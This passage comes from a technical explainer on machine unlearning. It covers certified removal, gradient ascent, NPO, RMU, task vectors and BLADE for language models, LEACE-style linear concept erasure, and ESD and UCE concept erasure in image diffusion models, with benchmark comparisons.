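Clipping to $C$ shortens a vector to length $C$ if it is longer, $g_t$ is the gradient on retained data, $\lambda$ now controls how strongly each step shrinks the weights, and $\xi_t$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The proof compares a run that starts from the original network with one that starts from the retrained reference. After the first clipping, the two sets of weights are at most $2C_0$ apart. The clipped gradients can add at most $2\eta C_1$ to this gap at each step, whatever the shape of the loss, and the noise blurs it. With $\lambda = 0$, a certificate after $T$ steps requires

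$$\sigma^2 = \frac{9\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2\, T}\,\big(C_0 + C_1\eta T\big)^2$$

The developer can then restore accuracy with ordinary training on the retained data. This does not weaken the certificate, because the training never uses the forget set.

In small tests, Koloskova and colleagues certified the removal of a random 10% of the data, at $\epsilon = 1$, from networks with about 4,000 and 20,000 weights. In one run with the larger network, which sorts small photographs into ten classes, accuracy fell almost to zero during 30 noisy steps and then recovered. That network needed 23 passes through the data to reach 50% accuracy, compared with 30 for retraining. They also used ResNet-18, a standard image network, but froze everything except a small new head of three layers. The saving over retraining then shrank to about 10% on the ten-class task, and to 32 passes instead of 34 on a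 task with 100 classes.

Larger models are a problem because the noise is added to every weight. For $d$ weights, the noise vector has length about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so at the same $\sigma$ it would be nearly 600 times as long in a model with 7 billion weights as in the one with 20,000. Dolgova and Stich found that noisy fine-tuning reduced the accuracy of ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer, from 88% to below 20%, and that 300 steps of further training did not restore it.

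They also give a general reason why such certificates are limited. The proof by Koloskova and colleagues covers any starting weights, including random ones. Suppose that 100 steps from the trained network reliably gave a certified and accurate result. By the same guarantee, 100 steps from random weights would give a nearly indistinguishable result, which would also be accurate. Retraining from scratch would then take only 100 steps too, so a certificate this broad cannot guarantee both good accuracy and a real saving over retraining.

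Dolgova and Stich respond by narrowing the guarantee. They estimate the distance between the original and retrained networks, and set the noise by this distance instead of the worst case. They also add the noise to one block of weights at a time. When they removed one of the ten classes of photographs, the unlearned network reached 83.4% accuracy on the test set, compared with 86.1% for the retrained reference. Unlearning took under a minute, while retraining took 46. But this excludes the time spent on the estimate, for which they trained ten pairs of networks with and without the deleted data, so the method is worthwhile only if one estimate serves many requests. Ten pairs are also too few to establish a bound that fails less than once in 100,000 runs, the failure rate that $\delta = 10^{-5}$ allows elsewhere in the certificate. The guarantee therefore depends on an estimate that might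 be wrong, as Dolgova and Stich acknowledge.

These tests involve networks with at most about 11 million weights, far fewer than a modern language model has. Certificates are also not guaranteed to hold after further training on new tasks. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (Hu, Duan and Zhang, 2026) analyses this case under the assumption that the weights stay in a region of bounded curvature.

### Examples, not concepts

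The word "certifiable" can also refer to a different guarantee. *PRUNE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attaches a small patch to a network. The patch provably changes the network's answer on a chosen example without changing its answers on the other training data, and an outside auditor can check this easily. But a network retrained without the example often still classifies it correctly, because it learned from similar ones, so a deliberate mistake may be a sign that the example was in the training data. The original weights also remain underneath the patch, so the method is a form of suppression rather than removal.

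Even a strict certificate covers only the examples in the forget set. Koloskova and colleagues treat removing a topic, such as Harry Potter, as a separate problem. Suppose a developer lists 500 pictures of Spiderman for deletion but misses another 1,000. A network retrained without the listed pictures would still learn to draw him from the rest. A perfect certificate would guarantee that the unlearned network behaves like the retrained one, so it could draw him just as well.

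## How do the faster methods change a language model's weights?

No certified method yet works on language models of useful size, so developers use approximate unlearning, which comes without a proof that the unlearning worked. Most of these methods briefly train the model further with a loss designed to make it forget, which takes little computing time. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), which presents a shared software framework for such experiments, puts the turnaround at about 15 minutes for a model with 1 billion weights.

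Qiu and colleagues group the losses by whether they act on the text the model produces, its full probability distribution over possible next words, or its activations (the values that pass between its layers).

### Gradient ascent

Training lowered the model's loss on the forget set, so the obvious idea is to raise it again. Let $p_\theta(y|x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the answer $y$ after the question $x$. The ordinary loss is $-\log p_\theta(y|x)$, and gradient ascent minimises its negative:

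$$L_{GA} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log p_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

Each step makes the forget-set answers less likely. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) reported that this made larger language models forget chosen passages with little or no loss of general performance.

Later tests were much less encouraging. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, used gradient ascent to make Llama-2-7B-chat forget 10 of TOFU's 200 invented authors. The model came closer to the retrained reference for a few steps and then moved away. Its utility, a combined score on the remaining invented authors, real authors and world facts, soon dropped to zero, and it wrote gibberish.

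The loss has no lower limit, because $\log p$ falls towards minus infinity as $p$ approaches zero, so the method has no natural stopping point. The gradient also grows as the model forgets. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct token's logit has size $1-p$, which is 0.01 for a memorised token with $p = 0.99$, but rises to 0.99 once $p$ has fallen to 0.01 and stays near 1 after that. In ordinary training the same formula makes the gradient shrink as the model learns, whereas gradient ascent pushes hardest on tokens the model has already stopped predicting. Because concepts share weights, these updates keep damaging everything else the model has learned.

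Gradient ascent doesn't retrace the original training either. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a new path through the weights that leaves the underlying representations largely intact.

The usual repair is to add a term for the retain set:

$$L_{GD} = L_{GA} + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[-\log p_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

This method is called gradient difference. A variant replaces the second term with the KL divergence between the new and original models' outputs on retained text, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Either version of the second term slows the damage, but the forget term can still fall without limit, so it can outweigh any finite loss on the retained text.

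*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) tested gradient difference on *MUSE* (2024), a benchmark in which a model must forget either the Harry Potter books or a collection of BBC news articles. The benchmark's main scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones. On the books, Llama-2-7B's score for the forgotten material fell to zero, but its score for the knowledge it was meant to keep also fell, to 0.004, compared with 0.687 for the retrained reference model.

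### A push that fades

Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimisation (NPO) to prevent this collapse. They started from direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. In NPO the forget-set answer is the worse one, and there is no better one. Let $r$ be the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability under the original model. The loss is

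$$L_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log(1 + r^\beta)\big]$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. The original probability does not depend on the current weights, so $\nabla \log r = \nabla \log p_\theta(y|x)$, and the gradient for one example is

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\beta r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}\,\nabla \log r \;=\; \frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y|x)$$

The last factor is the gradient of the gradient-ascent loss, so NPO takes the same step as gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight of $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. This weight is 1 at the start, when $r = 1$, and shrinks as the answer becomes less probable. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and a 20-token answer has become $e^{20}$ times less probable, so that each token is on average about 37% as probable as before. Then $r^\beta = e^{-2} \approx 0.135$ and the weight is about 0.24. At $r = e^{-60}$, the weight is about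 0.005.

The loss in negative preference optimization (NPO) cannot fall below zero. For a simple logistic classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient ascent moves the weights a distance that grows in proportion to the number of steps, while under NPO the distance grows only logarithmically.

On TOFU, a statistical test compared each unlearned model with the retrained reference, and a p-value above 0.05 counted as meaningful forgetting. When Llama-2-7B-chat had to forget 20 of the 200 authors, NPO with a retain term was the only method that passed while keeping most of the model's utility. With more weight on the retain term, it also passed when the model had to forget 100 or 180 authors. Because the test used at most 300 questions and only looked for a clear difference, passing it doesn't show that the two models are the same.

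The researchers were surprised that the retain term improved forgetting as well as utility. They suspect it preserves the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model produces a normal sentence with the wrong details, as the retrained reference model would.

The gentler method also removes less. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) compared the two methods' gradients and found that gradient ascent had the larger effect on the targeted data.

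In *Simplicity Prevails* (2024), Fan and colleagues identified a different weakness, which is that NPO measures everything against the original model. Every example starts with a weight of 1, whether the model knew the answer by heart or hardly at all. Their version, SimNPO, drops the original model and uses the average log-probability per token:

$$L_{SimNPO} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log p_\theta(y|x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

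Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\gamma$ is an adjustable margin. When $\gamma = 0$, the gradient weight is $2q^\beta/(1+q^\beta)$ divided by the length of the answer, where $q$ is the typical (geometric mean) probability of a token in the answer. With $\beta = 2.5$, the weight before that division is 0.87 for an answer with $q = 0.9$ and 0.006 for one with $q = 0.1$. SimNPO therefore acts mainly on answers whose tokens still have a high probability under the model.

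Toufikuzzaman and colleagues tested SimNPO and NPO on the Harry Potter books. SimNPO almost eliminated verbatim copying, scoring 0.002 compared with 0.342 for NPO. It scored 0.238 on questions about the books, compared with 0.303 for the retrained reference model, and 0.600 on the knowledge it was meant to keep.

### Scrambling the activations

Li and colleagues introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) together with the WMDP benchmark. RMU ignores the model's answers and works on the activations at one chosen layer. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be those activations for a text $x$ and $h_0(x)$ the original model's. The experimenter draws a random direction $u$ once, picks a length $c$, and minimises

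$$L_{RMU} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u \big\rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_0(x) \big\rVert^2$$

A step on a forget text moves its activations towards $c\,u$. This target is the same for every forget text, so the later layers receive less and less information about the text. The second term keeps the activations of retained texts close to their original values. Unlike the loss used in gradient ascent, this loss has a target and cannot fall below zero.

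The method can still fail if forget and retain texts produce similar activations at the chosen layer, because reducing one term of the loss then tends to increase the other. It can also leave knowledge in later layers intact, because the loss depends only on weights up to the chosen layer.

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues used RMU to make Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct forget 20 authors from TOFU. Afterward, the model assigned the true answers an average probability of 0.106, close to the retrained reference's 0.116, and utility was 0.572 compared with 0.591.

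### Training towards another answer

Instead of pushing the model away from an answer, one can train it towards a different one. This is ordinary training with new labels, so the loss is bounded:

$$L_{FG} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[-\log p_\theta(\tilde{y}|x)\big]$$

The replacement $\tilde{y}$ may be "I don't know", but Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way also gave such answers to common-sense questions. In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B learned to answer "I don't know" about 20 TOFU authors. With a KL term to protect other knowledge, its utility was only 21.7 out of 100. Another retention term raised utility to 72.7 and the forgetting score from 55.8 to 65.8.

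In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Eldan and Russinovich looked for replacements that fit the sentence. They trained a second copy of the model further on the Harry Potter books, which made it even more inclined to continue any text with wizards. A token whose logit rises in this copy probably belongs to the books. They lowered the logits of such tokens in proportion to the rise:

$$v_{target} = v_{original} - k\,\max(0,\; v_{copy} - v_{original})$$

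Suppose the text is "Harry Potter studies" and the original model gives "magic" a logit of 5 and "law" a logit of 4. If the copy gives them logits of 8 and 4, then with $k = 2$ the target is $-1$ for "magic" and 4 for "law", so "law" becomes the label. Eldan and Russinovich also replaced names from the books with ordinary ones, and trained the original model on the resulting labels.

The model completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger before the change, and with "a talking cat and a dragon" afterwards. The new answers are fluent, but some are false. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) reports that the model gave a Chris Moriarty as the author of *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets* and answered that J.K. Rowling did not write the series.

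Partial Model Collapse, from *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025), trains the model on replacement answers that it generates itself. A generative model that trains repeatedly on its own outputs tends to lose information, because rare outputs drop out of the samples and never return. The method causes this collapse only for the forget-set questions, so it never has to train on the true answers. Because a well-trained model produces the true answer most often, self-training could also converge on that answer, so the method has to favour samples that lead away from it.

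### Subtracting a task vector

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) proposed a method that needs no forgetting loss at all. One trains the original model, with weights $\theta_0$, further on the material to be removed, reaching weights $\theta_{ft}$. The difference between them is the task vector, and one subtracts a multiple of it:

$$\delta = \theta_{ft} - \theta_0, \qquad \theta' = \theta_0 - \lambda\,\delta$$

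For example, one can make a model's writing less toxic by training a copy on toxic text and subtracting the resulting change in weights, called a task vector, from the original model. If the training were a single gradient step, this would be exactly one step of gradient ascent. Over many steps the methods differ, because gradient ascent computes each new gradient at weights where the loss may be exploding, whereas a task vector comes from training that was converging. Subtracting the vector has the opposite effect to adding it only if the loss changes fairly evenly along that line.

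*Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) measured how well this works in image classifiers, using task vectors carried over from other models in 240 combinations. With $\lambda = 1$, accuracy on the targeted task fell by 35.2 percentage points on average, while accuracy fell by 4.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 6.7 on ImageNet, two image-recognition tests that served as controls. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the targeted task lost 23.0 points and the controls only 1.0 and 1.7. Beyond $\lambda = 1$, accuracy on the targeted task and the controls fell together, and near complete erasure, removing the last 8 points from the targeted task lowered accuracy on a control by 25 points.

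*When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) proves, for simple two-way classification tasks, that subtraction can remove one task when the others are unrelated to it or contradict it. But knowledge worth keeping often overlaps with the knowledge being removed, as vaccine research does with the hazardous parts of virology.

### BLADE and the methods it competes with

BLADE combines several of these ideas. It trains only a LoRA adapter, alternating a few ordinary steps on retained text with one forgetting step. The forget loss uses the entropy $H(p_t)$, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the $V$ possible tokens at position $t$ and is at most $\log V$. For a forget text of $N$ tokens,

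$$L_{forget} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \max\big(0,\; \tau \log V - H(p_t)\big)$$

Once the entropy reaches the fraction $\tau$ of its maximum, the token contributes no gradient, whereas under NPO its gradient only shrinks. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and $\tau = 0.8$, for example, this happens when the prediction is as uncertain as an even choice among about 12,000 tokens.

The forgetting step also includes a penalty for damage. Let $s$ be the amount by which the loss on retained text exceeds a set budget. BLADE minimises

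$$L_{forget} + \mu s + \frac{\rho}{2}\max(0, s)^2$$

and raises $\mu$ by $\rho|s|$ whenever the model exceeds the budget. When the model is within budget, $\mu$ comes down much more slowly, so one violation makes the method cautious for a long time.

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues removed parts of BLADE one at a time in a single run on the Harry Potter books. The full method had a combined score of 0.823. Removing the penalty lowered the score to 0.233, and training all the weights instead of an adapter lowered it to 0.459. Removing the steps on retained text, one of the method's three main features, barely changed it (0.819). BLADE takes roughly 1.5 to 2 times as long as most rivals but needs between a half and a fifth of the memory. Detaching the adapter brings the knowledge back, as with any adapter-based method.

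The table compares the methods on TOFU. The first three columns of numbers come from Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, who had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct forget 20 authors. The last column comes from a separate comparison by Dorna and colleagues. PDU, a 2025 method, also treats retained performance as a constraint but relaxes the penalty as quickly as it tightens it. AltPO, a preference method, trains the model towards plausible alternative answers.

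| Method | Probability of true answer | Utility | Overall, Toufikuzzaman and colleagues | Overall, Dorna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.116 | 0.591 | 0.677 | 0.58 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | – |
| Gradient difference | 0.047 | 0.435 | 0.617 | 0.009 |
| NPO | 0.213 | 0.393 | 0.590 | 0.15 |
| SimNPO | 0.842 | 0.597 | 0.255 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.106 | 0.572 | 0.691 | 0.52 |
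| AltPO | – | – | – | 0.15 |
| PDU | 0.004 | 0.592 | 0.797 | – |
| BLADE | 0.009 | 0.593 | 0.803 | – |

The two overall scores give very different results, partly because they measure different things. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues combine utility with how improbable the true answers are under the model and how little the model's answers overlap with them. On this scale BLADE and PDU score higher than the retrained reference, which can guess parts of some answers from the question alone. They have therefore overshot if the aim is to match that reference.

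Dorna and colleagues also score privacy, using membership inference, a statistical test of whether an example was in the training data. Gradient difference scored 0.97 for forgetting but only 0.003 for privacy. It had changed the model's output on the forget texts so much that they looked quite different from texts the model had never been trained on, which reveals that they were in the training data. The overall score is a harmonic mean, so one very low component makes the overall score low.

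SimNPO's results are harder to reconcile. In the comparison by Dorna and colleagues, it came first, with a forgetting score of 0.32 against the reference's 0.31. In the other comparison, the model still gave the true answers an average probability of 0.842 after SimNPO, so it had hardly forgotten anything. Different settings are the most likely explanation, since Dorna and colleagues gave every method 27 tuning trials. Of the methods tested in both comparisons, only RMU did well in each.

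It is too early to call BLADE the best method. On a model with 3 billion weights, PDU scored 0.857 on the same task and BLADE scored 0.836. PDU also did better on the BBC articles (0.577 against 0.544), but its score fell to 0.005 when the forget set was four times as large, and to 0.02 after two removals in a row. BLADE stayed between 0.523 and 0.552 throughout. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) reports the best overall TOFU score for another method, ROSU, but did not test it against BLADE or PDU. None of the three comparisons includes Partial Model Collapse.

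### What forgetting costs

The faster methods do the most damage to knowledge related to what they remove. The BBC articles are the hardest case in these tests because the articles to forget and the articles to keep come from the same source. The retrained reference scored 0.324 on questions about the forgotten articles and 0.552 on the retained ones. Gradient difference came close to the reference on the forgotten articles (0.329) but scored only 0.269 on the retained ones. NPO, SimNPO, RMU, PDU and BLADE scored between 0.434 and 0.513 on the retained articles, but they still scored between 0.495 and 0.628 on the articles they were supposed to forget. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues attribute this to entanglement and point out that the two sets of articles have nearly the same word frequencies (a similarity of 0.957 out of 1, compared with 0.391 for the books). That explanation is plausible,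 but similar vocabulary is only a rough indication that the two sets depend on the same weights.

Invented answers are harder to judge. In *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning*, the unlearned model answers questions about TOFU's fictional authors fluently but gives the wrong names. This is a success, because a model never trained on those authors would also have to guess. If the person were real, however, the model would be replacing a private fact with a false one, and a reader could not tell. Answering "I don't know" would be more honest, but the utility scores above show that it is difficult to limit this answer to the right questions.

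The results also depend heavily on settings. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) found that choosing the wrong layer alone could greatly change RMU's score. An earlier comparison had placed RMU below several preference-based methods on TOFU. After an automatic search chose layer 4 and $c = 4.39$, RMU scored 85.9 on the paper's own measure, well above all of those methods and second only to the paper's new method at 91.7. The weight of NPO's retain term also needs tuning. Zhang and colleagues set it to 5 to forget half of the authors in TOFU and 12 to forget 90% of them. But when they forgot only 10%, a weight of 5 made forgetting worse than a weight of 2 did.

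On TOFU, a researcher can notice such mistakes by comparing the result with the retrained reference. Dorna and colleagues nevertheless left privacy out of their tuning, because measuring it requires a retrained model that a developer would not normally have. They chose settings using only forgetting and utility scores, which cannot show when a method has continued after it should have stopped.

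## How is a concept removed, rather than a set of training examples?

To remove a concept, a developer first has to specify it, and as the Spiderman example showed, a list of training examples rarely does this well. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) points out that an image generator may have learned nudity or an artist's style from a large and unknown part of its training data. Filtering the data before training can still leave the concept in the model. The developers of Stable Diffusion filtered explicit images out of the training data for version 2.0, which took 150,000 hours of processor time to train. On 4,703 test prompts, a detector still found exposed body parts in 417 of its pictures, compared with 796 for version 1.4.

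Researchers may therefore specify a concept with a prompt instead, such as an artist's name, and rely on whatever the model associates with it. They may also use labelled examples, such as biographies marked as describing men or women. The examples don't have to come from the training data, since they only show which inputs have the concept. Researchers may also use a direction in activation space, such as the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she".

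The choice between defining a concept with a prompt and defining it with labels also affects how its removal is tested, and a model can pass one test but fail the other. With a prompt, the usual test is whether the model still produces the concept. With labels, it is whether a classifier can still predict the label from the model's activations.

### Linear erasure

A direction picked by hand may miss much of a concept. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, instead find the directions from labelled data. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows for a concept with two labels:

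1. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the activation $x$. It has a weight vector $w$ and decides by the dot product $w \cdot x$.
2. Remove the part of every activation that lies along $w$, replacing $x$ with $x - \frac{w \cdot x}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$. The classifier now gets the same reading from every input.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left and repeat, until no classifier does better than always guessing the commonest label.

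INLP must repeat the removal because several directions can each carry part of the information. Ravfogel and colleagues tested it on vectors representing thousands of individual words with strong male or female associations. At first a linear classifier told the two groups apart perfectly, but after 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%, no better than chance.

INLP can also remove a lot of unrelated information. When researchers used it to remove the 18 parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the language model BERT, 20 rounds deleted 360 of the 768 dimensions, and a classifier could still identify the part of speech better than by guessing. Most of this damage seems unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removed only the direction between the average male and female vectors. This single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as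 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed other relations between words less.

Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that some linear classifier can beat a constant guess, which ignores the input, exactly when the classes have different mean activations. By Jensen's inequality, for any linear classifier with output $b + Wx$ and any convex loss, the average loss on a class is at least the loss at the class's mean activation. If every class has the same mean, the classifier's output at that mean is a single constant, and guessing that constant for every input does at least as well as the classifier. The class means are equal exactly when every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with every label.

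LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the smallest change that achieves this. Let $\mu$ be the mean activation, $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the activations, and $C$ their covariance with the labels. Then

$$r(x) = x - \Sigma^{1/2}\, Q\, \Sigma^{-1/2}(x - \mu)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ "whitens" the activations, so that every coordinate has variance 1 and no two are correlated. $Q$ projects the whitened activations onto the columns of $\Sigma^{-1/2}C$, which keeps only the part that varies with the labels. $\Sigma^{1/2}$ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result. (If $\Sigma$ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place.) Of all maps $Ax + b$ that make the class means equal, this one moves the activations least in average squared distance. It removes at most one direction for a concept with two labels, and it removed 17 for the 18 parts of speech.

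A two-dimensional example shows what the formula does. Suppose the activations have mean zero and the identity as their covariance matrix. Half of them belong to a class centred on $(-0.6,\,0)$ and half to a class centred on $(0.6,\,0)$, so the classes differ only along the first axis. Whitening changes nothing here and $Q$ keeps only the first coordinate, so

$$r(x_1, x_2) = (0,\, x_2)$$

The point $(0.9,\,-1.2)$ moves to $(0,\,-1.2)$, and both class means move to the origin. If the two coordinates instead have a correlation of 0.5 and everything else is the same, the formula gives $r(x_1, x_2) = (0.5\,x_2,\; x_2)$, and the same point moves to $(-0.6,\,-1.2)$. LEACE replaces the first coordinate with its best linear prediction from the second, which on average preserves more of the original activation than setting it to zero.

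Because $r(x)$ has the form $Ax + b$, a developer can fold it into the weights. If the next layer computes $Mx + c$, then

$$M\,r(x) + c = (MA)\,x + (Mb + c)$$

Replacing $M$ with $MA$ and $c$ with $Mb + c$ has the same effect as erasing the concept first, and leaves no separate step that a user could switch off. In the uncorrelated example, this changes a neuron's weights from $(2, 3)$ to $(0, 3)$. But the concept is still present in the activation that enters the layer, so this only suppresses it, as cutting the readout weights did in the three-concept example. Removing the concept from the activation requires changing the layer that produces that activation. If that layer computes $x = Nu + d$, its new weights are $AN$ and its new offset is $Ad + b$.

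Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. The accuracy of a classifier trained to predict each person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often it correctly identified a profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

Belrose and colleagues also erased parts of speech at every layer of several language models, working from the first layer to the last because each edit changes what later layers receive. In the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model, the prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, whereas erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. This is good evidence that the model uses linearly encoded information about parts of speech, but these are very broad concepts, and Belrose and colleagues wanted to see tests on much narrower ones.

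### What a nonlinear classifier can still read

Four points show the limit of linear erasure. Class A contains $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, and class B contains $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, so the class depends on whether the two signs agree (exclusive-or). Both classes have their mean at the origin, so LEACE leaves all four points unchanged. A logistic regression trained on them learns weights of zero and gives each class a probability of one half, even though the signs still determine the class.

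Yet the product $x_1x_2$ is $1$ for every point in class A and $-1$ for every point in class B. A network needs only two hidden neurons to separate the classes, since

$$\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2) + \max(0,\, -x_1 - x_2)$$

is 2 for class A and 0 for class B. The later layers of a neural network are nonlinear in just this way, so the model itself may go on using a concept that no linear classifier detects.

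The same four points show that the guarantee doesn't extend to accuracy, which is not a convex loss. A straight line that separates $(1, 1)$ from the rest classifies three of the points correctly, while a constant guess gets only two. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives a similar warning about AUROC, a measure of how well a score ranks one class above the other. The guarantee also applies to the data as a whole, not to every subset. Ravfogel and colleagues note that gender may be hidden across all professions but still readable among nurses alone.

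Real data can behave like the exclusive-or example. After 35 rounds of INLP had reduced linear classifiers to chance, a network with one hidden layer still predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy.

Some researchers have also tried to erase concepts so that nonlinear classifiers can't detect them. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces INLP's linear classifiers with small neural networks and projects along their gradients. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) specifies toxicity by pairing each prompt with one toxic and one harmless continuation. It trains a small network to predict from each token's activation whether the continuation is toxic, while changing the language model's weights to make this impossible. Another loss term keeps the model's predictions on harmless text close to the original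 model's. On GPT-2 Small, the average toxicity score on the targeted prompts was 0.096, compared with 0.139 for NPO and 0.153 for RMU.

A concept hidden from one classifier may still be detectable by another. In earlier work that also trained networks to defeat a classifier, newly trained classifiers could often recover information that the original one had missed. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the activations, unless it uses detailed knowledge of how the data was generated.

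### Steering an image generator away from a concept

Researchers usually start with a prompt for the concept they want to remove from an image generator. A diffusion model begins with random noise and turns it into a picture over many steps. At step $t$, the network uses the noisy picture $x_t$ and the prompt $c$ to predict the noise, $\epsilon(x_t, c, t)$. The program then removes some of that noise. The network can also predict the noise with an empty prompt, $\epsilon(x_t, t)$. The difference between the two predictions shows which way the prompt pushes the picture.

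Gandikota and colleagues reverse that push. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), trains a copy of the model with weights $\theta$ and keeps the original, $\theta^*$, frozen. The training target for the concept $c$ is

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) \;\leftarrow\; \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t)\big]$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength. Suppose that, at one point in the picture, the original model predicts 0.2 with an empty prompt and 0.5 with "Van Gogh". At $\eta = 1$ the edited model learns to predict $-0.1$ for "Van Gogh". The edited model generates the half-finished pictures for this training itself, so the developer needs only the concept's name. The loss is the squared distance from the target.

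The result depends on which weights are trained. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, where the text enters the network, and mainly affects prompts that name the concept. ESD-u trains the other layers and affects the concept even in prompts that don't mention it.

Gandikota and colleagues tested ESD-x on five artists by asking 13 people to rate, from 1 to 5, their confidence that a picture was by the same artist as a set of real works. Real works by the artist scored 3.85 on average, works by similar artists 3.16, and the original model's imitations 3.21. After ESD-x, the imitations scored 1.12. To remove nudity, they used ESD-u, which reduced the number of pictures with exposed body parts from 796 to 134. They describe the removal as permanent even for users who have the weights, but they used only text prompts in these tests, and further training can restore an erased concept.

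### Rewriting the text layers with a formula

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced the training with a calculation that takes less than a minute. Their method, UCE, changes only the matrices that turn text into inputs for cross-attention. Let $W_0$ be one of these matrices, $E$ the list of concepts to erase and $P$ the list to preserve. Each concept has a vector $c$, its text embedding, and each concept to be erased has a replacement $c^*$. For an artist's name the replacement might be "art". UCE finds the $W$ that minimises

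$$\sum_{i \in E} \lVert W c_i - W_0 c_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W_0 c_j \rVert^2$$

This is a least-squares problem, so setting the derivative to zero gives the answer directly:

$$W = \Big(\sum_{i \in E} W_0 c_i^* c_i^\top + \sum_{j \in P} W_0 c_j c_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{i \in E} c_i c_i^\top + \sum_{j \in P} c_j c_j^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

An additional penalty on changes to $W$ ensures that the inverse exists, as *Empty SPACE* (2026) explains.

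Experimenters ran the same test on both methods. They erased one of ten objects, generated 500 pictures of each object and ran an image classifier on them. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which the classifier recognised the requested object.

| Erased object | Erased: original | ESD-u | UCE | Other nine: original | ESD-u | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 73.8 | 54.2 | 8.4 | 78.7 | 71.6 | 80.2 |
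| Garbage truck | 85.4 | 10.4 | 14.8 | 77.4 | 51.5 | 78.7 |
| French horn | 99.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 75.8 | 49.4 | 77.0 |
| Average of all ten | 78.2 | 12.6 | 2.6 | 78.2 | 63.2 | 79.8 |

ESD-u failed on churches because it sometimes removed only the crosses and left the buildings. UCE looks better at both erasing the target object and preserving other objects, but these results come from its own developers. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) also found that UCE erased objects most thoroughly of the methods it compared, but it found that UCE was the worst at preserving other objects.

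UCE is also limited in how many concepts it can erase before the model's other pictures get worse. Gandikota and colleagues erased up to 1,000 artists at once. A score for how well pictures matched ordinary prompts fell from 31.32 for the original model to 30.08 after 100 artists were erased and 21.06 after 500, by which point the pictures had clearly deteriorated.

UCE may be easier than ESD to use on newer generators. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), UCE applies to any architecture whose cross-attention uses linear projections. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) reports that ESD is incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, which removes noise on a different schedule.

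### Neighbours and synonyms

Someone who erases Van Gogh usually wants to keep Monet but also to block "the painter of *The Starry Night*". The formula for UCE shows why this is difficult. Suppose the developer erases one concept and gives no list of concepts to preserve, only a general penalty on changing $W$. If all text embeddings have length 1, the output for any other embedding $c'$ moves by

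$$W c' - W_0 c' = (c \cdot c')\,\big(W c - W_0 c\big)$$

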